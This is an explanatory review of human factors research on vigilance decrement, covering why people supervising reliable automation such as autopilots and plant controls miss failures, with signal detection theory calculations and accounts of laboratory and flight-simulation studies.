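# Vigilance decrement and missed failures when people monitor reliable automation

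## What does monitoring automation involve, and what counts as a miss?

Monitoring automation means watching a machine do a job that a person used to do, and stepping in when the machine gets it wrong. Airline pilots do this with autopilots, control-room operators with chemical plants and reactors, and drivers with cars that steer themselves. Most of these machines are so reliable that hours or months can pass without a failure, and the people watching then often miss one when it comes. Psychologists and engineers have studied the problem since the 1940s. Their oldest finding is the vigilance decrement, a fall in detection as a watch goes on, but time on watch is only one reason people miss failures.

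### The supervisor's job

In what engineers call supervisory control, a computer makes the moment-to-moment adjustments while a person sets its goals, watches the result and occasionally changes the instructions. Thomas Sheridan, in *Automation*, divides the person's work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience.

When an airliner cruises on autopilot, the autopilot moves the controls to hold the altitude and route the crew has entered. One of the two pilots is still the "pilot flying", and the other is the "pilot monitoring". Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), the pilot monitoring watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations from the intended flightpath and intervenes if necessary. The agency's later guidance,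 *Flightpath Management* (2022), makes every pilot on the crew responsible for knowing the current and desired flightpaths and for being able to fly the aircraft by hand.

Now suppose that the aircraft begins to sink slowly below its altitude. A pilot first has to compare the altimeter with the selected altitude and notice that they differ. The pilot then has to diagnose the cause. The autopilot may have dropped out of the mode that holds altitude, someone may have entered the wrong number, or the altimeter may be faulty, and each problem calls for a different remedy. Finally, the pilot has to take over and fly the aircraft back to the right altitude. If any of these three steps fails, the aircraft keeps sinking. A committee that advises the FAA on airline training lists Colgan Air flight 3407, Air France flight 447 and Asiana flight 214 as the leading examples of accidents to which poor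 monitoring contributed. The committee also faults the airlines' procedures and training, so pilot inattention alone doesn't explain these accidents.

### From radar screens to control rooms

Research on the problem began with radar watches in the Second World War, a task that involved no autopilot. British aircraft patrolled the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, and an observer on board watched a radar screen for the small blip that a U-boat made. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from a US National Research Council study of tank crews, reports that observers missed blips more and more often as their watch went on, despite extensive training and obvious reasons to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the practical aim as finding the best length for a shift. Mackworth built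 a laboratory imitation of the radar watch and confirmed that detection falls with time.

A radar observer uses a working set to look for something out at sea, while someone who monitors an autopilot looks for a fault in the machine itself. The wartime research was readily applied to cockpits and control rooms because both jobs involve long uneventful stretches and a rare event that matters a great deal. It applied only in part, however, since the radar observer had no machine with a long record of good work to rely on and no process to bring back under control.

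In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She starts with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and tries to remove them from the system, but leaves them the tasks that can't be automated. Those tasks are monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge argues that automation prepares people badly for both.

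Taking over requires skill at the controls, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge writes that a formerly experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one after a long period of monitoring. Knowledge of the plant fades as well, because people retrieve best what they use often, and because they learn this kind of thing only by acting and seeing the results. The operator also lacks a feel for the current state of the process. In the plants Bainbridge describes, manual operators might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get that feel, but an operator who has to take over in a hurry doesn't have that time. A process that needs a human takeover also probably has something wrong with it and will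 need unusual actions.

Bainbridge thought people were poorly suited to monitoring, even though it looks easy. Citing Mackworth, she held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can replace the person watching, but someone still has to notice when the alarm is broken, and operators do not closely watch equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them write readings in a log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for its effects until the fault is too large to correct. If the company installed a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person, no person can check its decisions as they happen, and the operator can only judge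 whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge cited studies that support some of her argument, but she did not test the whole. Her word "impossible" is also stronger than Mackworth's experiments warrant, since his observers got worse at detecting signals over time but did not stop detecting them. Her argument about taking over implies that the most successful automation may require the most spending on training, because operators who rarely have to step in don't get the practice that frequent alarms provide.

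### Counting misses

An event is anything the monitor has to judge, such as a sweep of the radar, a reading on a dial or a decision by the automation. A signal is an event that calls for a response, and a failure is a signal that consists of a fault in the automation. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, a review of vigilance research, sets out four possible outcomes. The monitor can report a signal (a hit), fail to report one (a miss), report one that is not there (a false alarm), or stay silent when there is nothing to report (a correct rejection). The miss rate is the share of signals that do not get a correct response in the time allowed, and the hit rate is the share that do.

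Under that definition, what counts as a miss depends on which response a study treats as "correct" and how long "the time allowed" is. Suppose the pilot notices the sinking altitude after forty seconds. That is a hit in a study that allows a minute but a miss in one that allows thirty seconds. Suppose instead that the pilot notices it at once but blames the altimeter and does nothing. That would be a hit in an experiment on noticing but a miss in one on recovering the aircraft. So two miss rates are comparable only if the studies required the same response within the same time.

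Three further quantities describe how busy the display is and how rare the signals are. The event rate is the number of events per minute, including both signals and non-signals. The signal rate is the number of signals per hour or per session. Prevalence is the share of events that are signals. A display with 15 events a minute shows 900 in an hour, and if 18 of them are signals, the prevalence is 2%. If the event rate doubles while the signal rate stays at 18 an hour, the prevalence drops to 1%.

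Automation failures can be far more common in the laboratory than at work. In *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*, Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2022) recorded the brain activity of 18 people as they judged whether a simulated aircraft had chosen the right way around an obstacle. The aircraft chose wrongly in 40% of trials, far more often than an airline would accept from an autopilot, because the researchers needed many errors for their recordings.

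### Seeing less or reporting less

The miss rate alone is a poor measure of how well someone can detect signals. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) shows why with a memory test. A participant who studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again and says "yes, I saw this one" every time scores 100%, but may remember nothing. To find out, the tester has to mix in new faces and count how often the participant says yes to those. Similarly, a monitor who reports a failure at every event never misses one, but the reports don't distinguish failures from normal events.

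Signal detection theory is the standard way to distinguish between people's ability to tell signals from non-signals and their readiness to report them. According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, the psychologist Donald Broadbent explained the theory to other vigilance researchers at a 1961 symposium, and many of them adopted it soon afterwards.

The theory assumes that every event gives the observer some amount of evidence for a signal. The amount varies, even between identical events, because of noise in the nervous system and wandering attention. The amounts follow one bell curve for non-signals and another, with a higher average, for signals. The curves overlap, so some non-signals produce more evidence than some signals. The observer therefore has to pick a level of evidence, called the criterion, and report a signal whenever the evidence exceeds it. The hit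 rate H is the share of the area under the signal curve that is above the criterion, and the false-alarm rate F is the same share for the non-signal curve.

From these two rates one can calculate two measures, for which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion to a standard normal score, meaning the number of standard deviations above or below the average at which that proportion of a bell curve lies to the left. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 0.99 and z(0.02) is about −2.05. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations. At zero the observer cannot tell signals from non-signals at all. The criterion measure, c, is the distance of the criterion from the point midway between the two averages. A positive value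 means that the observer leans towards saying no, and therefore has fewer hits and fewer false alarms. (Some authors leave out the minus sign, which turns the reading of c around.)

Suppose an observer detects 84% of signals early in a watch and 69% later, while the false alarm rate falls from 2% to 0.5%. To convert these rates to counts, assume each part of the watch contains 10,000 events, of which 200 are signals.

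| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 84% | 69% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Signals missed, of 200 | 32 | 62 |
| False alarms, of 9,800 non-signals | 196 | 49 |
| d′ | 3.05 | 3.07 |
| c | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Misses nearly double, but d′ hardly changes. The observer can tell signals from non-signals as well as before and has only become less willing to report doubtful cases. The share of correct judgments rises from 97.7% to 98.9% because false alarms fall by more than misses rise. Someone who tracked only accuracy would conclude that the observer had improved.

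If hits fell by the same amount but false alarms stayed at 2%, d′ would instead drop from 3.05 to about 2.55, a real loss of sensitivity. Readers cannot tell these two cases apart if a study reports only hits, yet the right remedy depends on which one occurred. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion has moved. Remedies aimed at the criterion can help these inspectors, but would fail if the inspectors had become less able to see the faults.

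A stricter criterion is sometimes appropriate. Many vigilance studies report the criterion as β, which is how many times more likely the evidence must be given a signal than given a non-signal before the observer reports a signal. Gawron gives the best β as the ratio of non-signals to signals, multiplied by the stakes on a non-signal (the gain from a correct rejection plus the loss from a false alarm) and divided by the stakes on a signal (the gain from a hit plus the loss from a miss). In the example, non-signals outnumber signals by 49 to 1, so an observer with equal stakes on both should use a β of 49. The observer's actual β rises from about 5 to about 24. The early β is best when roughly ten times as much is at stake on a signal as on a non-signal, and the later β is best when only about twice as much is. The later criterion might be sensible for a factory inspector but would be a bad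 one for a pilot.

All these calculations assume that both curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal width especially doubtful, and researchers cannot check it from simple yes-or-no reports. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite z score, so researchers have to adjust them first. Such rates are common when a session contains only a few signals. Calculating the false-alarm rate also requires a count of non-signals. Researchers can count these in a stream of separate items, but for a pilot's continuous view of an altimeter, they must first decide how to divide it into events.

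### Four ways to fail

A monitor can miss a failure because detection has declined during the watch, whether through lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion for reporting signals, or lapses in attention to the display. Even a fresh observer can miss a failure when failures are rare, because people who hardly ever see a signal become less ready to report one. Trust can also reduce how often people check the automation. A pilot who has seen the autopilot hold altitude on a thousand flights may look at the altimeter less often than the autopilot's possible failures warrant, which researchers call complacency. Finally, an operator who takes no part in control loses track of what the system is doing and why.

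*Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017) groups falling vigilance, complacency and the loss of situation awareness under the label "out of the loop". That label is more useful if kept for the passive operator, because the causes act at different points. Signal detection theory describes a person who has looked at the evidence and must decide whether to report it. A complacent pilot may never have looked, while a passive one may see that the altitude is wrong and still not know what to do about it.

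## How much does detection fall during a watch?

Mackworth called his imitation of the radar watch the Clock Test. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white face, one step every second. Occasionally it moved two steps at once, and the observer had to report this double jump. The jump was easy enough to see, but the blank face showed no trace of it once the pointer had moved on. Shalev gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, and Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives it as about 12 per half-hour. At those rates, observers saw 24 to 36 signals an hour among about 3,600 movements, so at most about 1% of movements were signals. Some observers did this for two hours without a break.

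Detection fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Shalev calls the same fall drastic. Both descriptions can be right. If an observer's detection rate falls ten percentage points, from 85% to 75%, the miss rate rises by two-thirds, from 15% to 25%.

A half-hour break restored performance, but a warning did not prevent the loss. In one condition, Mackworth gave observers a second display showing an aircraft and told them that the aircraft would enter a danger zone after an hour, when they should be on high alert and expect more signals. They did no better than the other observers.

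### The size and speed of the fall

Other laboratories found the same pattern with different amounts of loss. *The vigilance decrement* redraws three detection curves from a 1963 review, which show losses of about 10 to 20 percentage points. All three come from tasks with about 30 signals an hour that always appeared in the same place. In one, detection falls from near 85% to about 75%. In another, it falls from about 67% to slightly above 50% after two hours. In the third, it falls from about 72% to slightly above 50% in 80 minutes.

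In *Predicting Human Performance III* (1972), the psychologist Warren Teichner made the broadest early attempt to find a typical figure. He collected 37 studies in which people watched for a simple visual signal, and he plotted their detection rates against time. The points formed no pattern, and sorting the studies by signal rate, signal duration or event rate did not help much. The data became orderly only when he grouped the studies by starting level, the percentage of signals that observers detected when fresh.

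On average, detection fell by about 10 percentage points. Half of the loss came within 15 minutes and nearly all of it within 35. This agrees with the usual statement that the decline is complete after 20 to 35 minutes, as expected, since that statement rests largely on Teichner's work.

Many studies found losses well above the 10-point average, and about as many found smaller ones. In studies where detection started at 90 to 99%, it levelled off near 70%, a loss of more than 20 points, while studies that started at 30 to 39% showed no decline. Teichner got the 10-point figure by assuming that all the curves had the same shape and smoothing them accordingly.

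The starting levels are also uncertain. Few of the studies had properly tested their observers beforehand, so Teichner used the highest detection rate reported in the first 30 minutes. Most of the decline has usually happened by then, so a study that reported only one average for the half-hour would seem to start too low and decline too little. Where a study reported several early readings, the highest was partly luck, and later readings would tend to be lower even if detection had not changed. The first error understates the decline and the second overstates it, and nobody can tell from the published data which is larger. Teichner admitted that the estimates were probably far off and described the underlying studies as weak, partly because their observers had had so little practice.

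Detection can also fall much faster than it did on Mackworth's clock. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 2019 experiment that compared people with jumping spiders over three periods of about four minutes each. The people's rate of correct detections fell from about 80% to 70%, and the spiders' fell from 57% to 40%.

The decline appears both online and in the laboratory. In 2016 Thomson, Besner and Smilek gave an online task in which people watched a stream of words and responded to the names of four-legged animals. Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues (2018), in *Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?*, repeated it in a laboratory with 130 students. Each word appeared for a fifth of a second, a new one came every 1.3 seconds, and 10 words in every 100 were signals. Over about 12 minutes, detections fell and responses slowed, as they had online. Detections fell only a little among students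 who saw just animals and everyday objects. Other students also saw lures, such as "lobster" and "canary", and their detections dropped over the first three blocks of words, then partly recovered in the last two.

### What makes the fall steeper

The rate of events strongly affects detection, even when most events require no response. When events come quickly, people detect fewer signals and detect them more slowly, and their performance usually declines more during the watch. *Vigilance and Target Detection* gives 5 events a minute as an example of a slow rate and 30 as a fast one. Performance was still worse at the fast rate when several researchers raised the number of signals in proportion to the number of events, so the lower prevalence of signals that usually comes with a fast rate does not explain the effect by itself. Irregular timing also makes detection harder, because the observer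 has to look all the time. An observer who knows that an event comes exactly every 12 seconds can rest in between.

Detection is also lower, and less steady over the watch, when signals are dim or quiet. In one experiment with pulses of sound, the researchers abruptly turned up the volume halfway through the session, and detection improved for the rest of it.

Teichner also distinguished static signals, such as a spot of light, from dynamic ones, which keep the eye moving or readapting. Nearly all the unusually large losses came from dynamic tasks, such as following a clock hand or an oscillating pointer, or watching a flashing light for a brighter flash. The largest losses came from watching a clock hand that swept round continuously and sometimes paused. They were so large that Teichner left this task out of the main analysis, and the average of 10 points does not include it. Teichner thought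 that dynamic tasks added eye fatigue to the ordinary decline.

Eye fatigue is probably not the whole explanation. Teichner also reports data from C. H. Baker, who used the sweeping hand with about one pause every three minutes and varied how long the pauses lasted. With pauses of 0.6 and 0.8 seconds, the losses were mostly no larger than in ordinary tasks, but with shorter pauses they were very large, even though the eyes followed the same moving hand in every condition. Tired eyes might miss a short pause and catch a long one, so Baker's results don't rule out fatigue. They do show that the decline on the same display can be small or severe depending on how long the signal lasts.

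### Signals that stay on the screen

An observer who briefly looks away can miss a double jump entirely but can still find a warning light that stays on. In a 1971 book, Broadbent concluded from the existing research that detection does not fall during a watch when the signals are long-lasting.

Jack Adams and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested this kind of signal in a series of experiments for the US Air Force. *Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance* (Adams, 1963) describes the first, which used a simulated air-defence screen with six aircraft symbols, each normally showing the letter G. Every minute or every five minutes, on average, one of the letters changed to an F for 20 seconds. The session lasted three hours, far longer than the watches in which detection had collapsed in other laboratories, but detection stayed at or above 96% in every condition and showed no trend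 over time. With other displays and signals lasting only five seconds, people still detected 98% of signals over two and a half hours.

People did take longer to respond as the watch went on. P. D. McCormack had found the same slowing in 1958, during watches of 40 to 50 minutes. That year, H. M. Jenkins had people watch a pointer for double jumps while pressing a button whenever a light flashed. As time passed, they missed more of the jumps and took longer to respond to the light. L. Buck concluded in a 1966 review that slower responses and missed signals reflect the same underlying change.

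In Adams's experiments the slowing never exceeded two seconds over three hours and was usually under one second. It did not grow from day to day when people came back for ten sessions. In two experiments it disappeared when people had to make a decision about each signal, such as whether the symbol was in the upper or lower half of the screen, rather than just report it. Making them remember earlier numbers on the display did not have this effect. Adams concluded that the vigilance decrement was no serious threat to most systems of this kind.

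People who supervise automation tend to find a failure late, rather than miss it altogether, if it stays visible. For example, if an autopilot lets the aircraft sink below its set altitude, the altimeter shows the error, which grows until someone corrects it. Whether a late discovery is good enough depends on the time available. A one-second delay hardly matters to an airliner at cruising height, but a car at 110 kilometres an hour travels about 30 metres in that time.

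This reassurance has two limits. First, some failures don't stay visible. A defective item on a production line moves on, and, as Bainbridge pointed out, automatic control can hide a fault by correcting for its effects. Second, Adams's observers knew that signals were coming and usually got one every few minutes. Their detection times for lasting signals may not hold for an operator who has gone months without a failure.

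Adams also found that people took longer to notice a change in a symbol that stood apart from the other five. In the first experiment, this extra delay grew during the session. People seem to have watched the cluster and increasingly neglected the separate symbol. Control room operators could have the same problem with one important dial on a far wall.

### Simple and complex displays

It is unclear whether having more to watch reduces the decline in detection. Adams thought the poor results from clocks and radar screens belonged to an earlier kind of technology, and that modern operators with many things to watch would do better. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes a 1963 experiment by Harry Jerison in which people watched three displays at once. Their detection began to fall from the first signal, sooner than with a single display. Other researchers found that making a task more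 mentally demanding could reduce the decline, but the decline returned once the demand rose above a fairly low level.

Adams probably got good results more because the signals lasted than because the screens were crowded. In one experiment, a single display stayed blank until a number appeared for five seconds, and response times still rose only slightly. Increasing the number of symbols from 6 to 36 made people slower throughout the session but did not make them slow down more as it went on.

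Practice may also explain some of the disagreement. In 1981 Fisk and Schneider gave people several hundred practice trials on a task, until they could do it almost without effort. Their performance on it then stayed level through the watch, but declined on tasks that still needed deliberate attention. Most vigilance experiments use people who have barely learned the task, so these experiments may overstate the decline for experienced operators.

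### Many misses without a decline

The share of signals people miss and the decline in their detection rate during a watch are separate measures, and a task can have a high miss rate with little decline, or the reverse. Suppose an observer detects 85% of signals in the first half-hour of a two-hour watch and 75% in each of the other three half-hours, with the signals spread evenly. The observer misses 22.5% of them. At a constant 85% detection rate, the observer would still have missed 15%, so two-thirds of the misses would have happened without any decline. Replacing the observer every half-hour could prevent at most the other third.

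In some tasks, detection does not fall during a watch. Vigilance research began with radar, but Teichner found only two usable sets of data from simulated radar, and neither showed a decline. In one of them, however, the observers detected fewer than 40% of the signals even at their best, early in the watch. Measuring only the change over time would have missed this poor performance.

A US Army research plan, *Human Factors Research on Vigilance Performance* (1961), describes the same pattern as typical of the more complex tasks, with detection low almost from the start and changing little afterward. This seems to contradict Adams, whose complex displays produced hardly any misses, but Adams's signals stayed on the display for observers to find. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites the Adams group's work as another example of many misses without a decline, which doesn't fit the detection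 rates in Adams's own report.

Group averages can also mislead. The Army plan cites an experiment in which 20 to 50 percent of the observers did not show the decline that appeared in the group as a whole. People also differ consistently in how many signals they detect. When researchers retested the same observers within a four-week period, their scores on visual tasks correlated at 0.82 to 0.91, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position. But the plan also cites evidence that people who do well on one monitoring task often do not do well on another, which would make it hard for an employer to select good watchers with a test.

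## Does the watcher see less, report less or stop looking?

Detection can fall during a watch because observers get worse at telling signals from non-signals (a loss of sensitivity), want more evidence before they report a signal (a stricter criterion), or spend more of the time not attending to the display (more frequent lapses). Psychologists have argued since 1963 about how much each contributes.

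In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory reported that observers' criteria became stricter during a watch while d′ held steady. The same year, Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor reported that d′ fell. *The vigilance decrement*, which traces the argument over six decades, points out that the tasks differed. Broadbent and Gregory's observers responded at most about once a minute, while Mackworth and Taylor's responded every five seconds. Mackworth and Taylor also used the sweeping clock hand that gave the largest losses in Teichner's survey. Reluctance to report signals can't explain their result, because d′ fell even in forced-choice tests, where the criterion doesn't matter.

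### Seeing less

Jane Mackworth then looked for the conditions under which d′ falls during a watch. In 1965 she had people watch for an occasional brighter flash, and d′ fell when the ordinary flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly. In 1968 she compared the sweeping hand with the jumping pointer of Norman Mackworth's Clock Test, and d′ fell only with the sweeping hand.

The psychologist Raja Parasuraman proposed a more general rule and tested it in 1979. In his first experiment, people listened to sounds that came 15 or 30 times a minute, for three 15-minute periods. Some heard bursts of noise and had to report any that contained a tone. Parasuraman called this a simultaneous task because each burst contained all the information they needed. Others heard tones and had to report any that was slightly louder than the rest. This task was successive because they had to compare each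 tone with their memory of the usual one. Signals came about once a minute at the slow rate and twice at the fast rate, so about 7% of the sounds were signals at both rates.

Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, as they would if everyone's criterion had become stricter. But d′ fell only in the group that made successive comparisons at the fast rate.

A second experiment used a pair of flashing lights. When the signal was a slight dimming of both lights, which people could notice only by remembering earlier flashes, d′ fell. It did not fall when only one light dimmed and people could compare it with the other, or when a small circle appeared in one of the lights. Parasuraman concluded that sensitivity falls when a task combines a load on memory with a fast event rate. *The vigilance decrement* offers another explanation for the first experiment. The tones were nearly identical, so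 the brain's response to them may have faded with repetition, while hearing many bursts of noise need not dull the response to a tone. The second experiment seems to support the memory explanation, because d′ did not fall when one light dimmed slightly, even though flashes with and without that signal also looked very similar.

Later studies found losses of sensitivity in tasks where Parasuraman's rule did not predict them. In 1983, Nuechterlein, Parasuraman and Jiang showed people a stream of blurred digits and asked them to report every zero. Sensitivity fell within five minutes, even though the task did not require people to remember the previous digit.

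In 1995, See and colleagues published a meta-analysis of this research, covering 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. For each condition, they took the drop in sensitivity from the first period of the watch to the last and divided it by a measure of the random variation in the scores. The median was 0.55, and the average was higher, at 0.73, because of a few very large drops, one of them near 5. Sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions. They concluded that a real loss of the ability to discriminate was much more common than earlier reviewers had believed.

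Event rate still mattered, but in a more complicated way than Parasuraman had proposed. For successive comparisons of physical features such as brightness, the predicted loss grew from near zero at the slowest event rates to about 1.0 at the fastest. For simultaneous judgments about symbols such as digits, it grew to about 0.5. In the other two combinations, the loss got slightly smaller as events came faster. These figures can't be converted directly into numbers of missed signals, and they depend on each study having measured sensitivity correctly, which later critics doubted.

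The most popular explanation for falling sensitivity is resource theory, which holds that people have a limited supply of mental resources and that a demanding watch uses it up faster than they can replenish it. They then process each event less well and find it harder to tell signals from non-signals. Successive comparisons at a fast rate should use the most resources, because the observer has to hold a standard in memory and apply it again every two seconds.

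Resource theorists reject the older view that watches are easy and that performance falls because people are under-aroused. Grier et al. (2003) point out that people report a high workload on the NASA Task Load Index questionnaire after a laboratory watch. Physiological measurements also fit the theory. *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings* (Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues, 2017) reports that blood flows more slowly through the brain as a watch goes on, and that it slows more in successive tasks than in simultaneous ones.

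Neither workload scores nor blood flow measurements show that a mental resource has run out. A high workload score means that people found the watch an effort. Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, distinguish the oxygen that blood delivers to the brain from the oxygen the brain consumes. The brain's total energy use stays nearly constant whether a person is working on a task or resting, and local blood flow changes by 5% at most. They add that after decades of research nobody has agreed on what a "cognitive resource" is. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) likewise calls the theory qualitative and vague at best. Without an independent way to measure resources, researchers tend to infer depletion from the same decline that depletion is supposed to explain.

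Chong and Baldwin suggest that fatigue comes instead from the connections between brain cells strengthening with use during the day until sleep resets them. But a half-hour break was enough to restore detection in Mackworth's observers, and it is hard to see how so short a break could reset these connections.

### Reporting less

Oddly, the criterion in Broadbent and Gregory's 1963 study became stricter but hits did not fall, so there was no vigilance decrement for the criterion to explain. Their 1965 experiments were more convincing. A light flashed every 3.5 seconds, and between one and about 3.5 times a minute the flash was slightly brighter. After every flash, observers said whether it was a signal and whether they were sure. These ratings provided much more data than the usual occasional button press, and the researchers found no sign of a fall in d′.

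Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun got the same result in 1969 with a different display. Every two seconds people saw a row of six disks, and in 2% to 36% of the rows one disk was slightly larger than the others. Hits and false alarms both tended to fall during the watch. The criterion rose a little, and d′ did not change.

By 1977 there were several dozen such studies, about half of the newer ones from industry. John Swets, who had helped to develop signal detection theory, reviewed them and found that observers usually adopted a progressively stricter criterion as the watch went on. This often explained the whole fall in hits, and almost always part of it. Where d′ fell significantly, it fell by about 20%.

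Signal detection theory describes the change in criterion but does not explain it. The usual explanation is expectancy. In 1955 James Deese proposed that observers keep a running average of how often signals have come and use it to predict future signals. Craig made this account more exact in 1978, arguing that observers first overestimate how common signals are and then adjust until they report signals about as often as they occur, which psychologists call probability matching.

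In the worked example from the first section, the observer makes 364 reports early in the watch, when there are only 200 signals. Of those reports, 168 are hits and 196 are false alarms. Later the observer makes 187 reports, of which 138 are hits and 49 are false alarms. The ratio of reports to signals drops from 1.8 to 0.9, and the hit rate falls by 15 points as a side effect. Craig reanalysed 30 published studies and found that this kind of adjustment in how often observers report accounted for much of the rise in the criterion.

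Training may be the source of the early overestimate. Experimenters often include many signals in practice sessions so that people learn what a signal looks like. For example, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley made half of the practice events signals but only 20% of those in the watch itself, though they did tell people that signals would be less frequent (*Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*). Craig himself blamed poor training. Fraulini and colleagues reply that we can't assume training is this poor in vigilance experiments generally.

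If Craig is right, part of the laboratory decrement comes from newcomers learning how rare signals are. An operator with years of experience already knows this and should show less of a decline during a shift, but only because their criterion is strict from the start, so they would miss signals from the first minute. Matching also doesn't take into account how serious a miss is compared with a false alarm. Without feedback, observers can estimate the signal rate only from the signals they noticed, so every miss makes signals seem rarer than they are.

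### Not looking

In 1963 Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett proposed that the observer's most important decision is whether to attend to the display at all. When people look away, daydream or doze, they report nothing, which reduces both hits and false alarms.

Lapses make the standard calculations misleading. Suppose that later in the watch the observer from the worked example is as sensitive and as willing to report as before, but daydreams a fifth of the time. The hit rate drops from 84% to 67.2% and the false-alarm rate from 2% to 1.6%. The formulas now give a d′ of 2.59 instead of 3.05, and a c of 0.85 instead of 0.53. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the observer had lost sensitivity and adopted a stricter criterion.

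Underload theory, one of psychologists' two main explanations for lapses, attributes them to boredom. A watch is monotonous and requires few responses, so people turn to their own thoughts for stimulation. If this is right, giving them more to do should help, but Fraulini and colleagues cite studies, including Grier et al.'s, in which keeping people continuously busy with the task did not improve their performance.

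The other explanation, resource control theory, comes from a 2015 paper by Thomson, Besner and Smilek. They argue that attention is limited but that a watch doesn't use it up. Instead, people gradually lose control over where their attention goes, so more of it drifts to thoughts unrelated to the task. This fits well with Norman Mackworth's early finding that a telephone call in the middle of a watch could reduce the decrement, even though a call provides little rest. Chong and Baldwin describe experiments in which people performed better and stayed engaged longer when they were rewarded for good performance. But tired people can also try harder for a reward, so this doesn't rule out depletion.

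Most of this evidence comes from people watching for tones and flashes. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, studied mind wandering in people supervising an autopilot. Sixteen volunteers from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, all new to the task, watched an unmanned aircraft steer around obstacles on a radar screen. About every 45 seconds the autopilot chose a way round, and they had to acknowledge the manoeuvre or, if it was going to cause a collision, order a change of height. Each person did two 50-minute sessions on different days. The autopilot chose wrongly 40% of the time in one session and 7% in the other. Roughly every two minutes, participants answered a question on a second screen about what they had been thinking.

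Thoughts unrelated to the task made up 30% of the answers in the first ten minutes and 47% in the last ten. People's minds wandered about equally often with the better autopilot and the worse one. Gouraud and colleagues had expected more mind wandering with the better one, on the theory that people who trust a machine feel free to think about something else. People did trust the better autopilot more, rating it 3.8 out of 5 on average against 2.9 for the worse one, but those who trusted the autopilot more did not report more mind wandering.

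People's pupils were smaller and they blinked more when their minds were elsewhere, which suggests they were taking in less from the screen. But the experiment doesn't show that mind wandering caused missed failures. People caught roughly nine in ten of the autopilot's errors, and none of the reports that came soon after one of their actions coincided with a missed collision. Nor does the experiment show what happens with automation that almost never fails, since even the better autopilot made several errors in a session. People also rated the work as undemanding, at under 2 out of 5 in both sessions. This is a problem for applying resource theory to autopilots, because the theory's supporters rely on people finding it hard work to keep watch.

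A later study from the same laboratory separates the effect of time spent monitoring from that of the wait between events. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, tracked the eyes of 12 people who supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. The screen showed altitude, speed, heading and flap position, which all drifted slightly. Every 8 to 92 seconds, the autopilot made a larger change to one of them for three seconds. The supervisor had to judge the change correct if it went in the same direction as the previous one and incorrect otherwise.

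People responded more slowly after longer waits for a change. In the seconds before the change, their eyes had moved around the screen less and rested longer in one place. As the session went on, people blinked more often and for longer, which usually indicates falling alertness, but their responses did not slow, and they judged about 90% of the changes correctly throughout.

So a supervisor may disengage within a minute or two of nothing happening, even early in a shift, and may still respond well late in a shift if something has just happened. However, the study was small, and its participants had a break halfway through. The researchers also excluded changes that got no response, about 10% by their count, so the results cover slow and wrong answers but not misses. A statistical model based on eye movements correctly predicted whether the next response would be fast or slow only 56% of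 the time at best, compared with 50% for guessing.

### When false alarms are already near zero

In 2016 Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that much of the evidence for lost sensitivity came from a measurement flaw. A stricter criterion lowers both hits and false alarms. But many modern vigilance tasks are so short or so easy that people hardly ever give a false alarm. If the false-alarm rate is already near zero, it can't fall much further, so only hits appear to drop. The formulas then give a lower sensitivity even if only the criterion has changed.

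Suppose a stricter criterion, and nothing else, lowers an observer's hit rate from 84% to 69%, and the false-alarm rate starts at 0.2%. Because d′ is unchanged, the false-alarm rate must fall to about 0.04%. In a block of 200 non-signals, the average number of false alarms then falls from 0.4 to less than 0.1, so most observers will make none in either block. For those observers, a researcher has to enter the same tiny false-alarm rate for both blocks and will calculate that d′ has fallen by 0.5.

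To test the idea, Thomson and colleagues used the online animal-name task that Claypoole and colleagues later repeated in a laboratory. One group saw 50 lures and the other saw none. The lures were names of animals without four legs, which were as common as the signals and tempted people into false alarms. Sensitivity calculated from all the words fell in both groups. When the researchers compared responses to signals with responses to only the lures, the criterion still became stricter but sensitivity did not fall. They concluded that the supposed loss of sensitivity in many standard tasks may be a change in willingness to respond.

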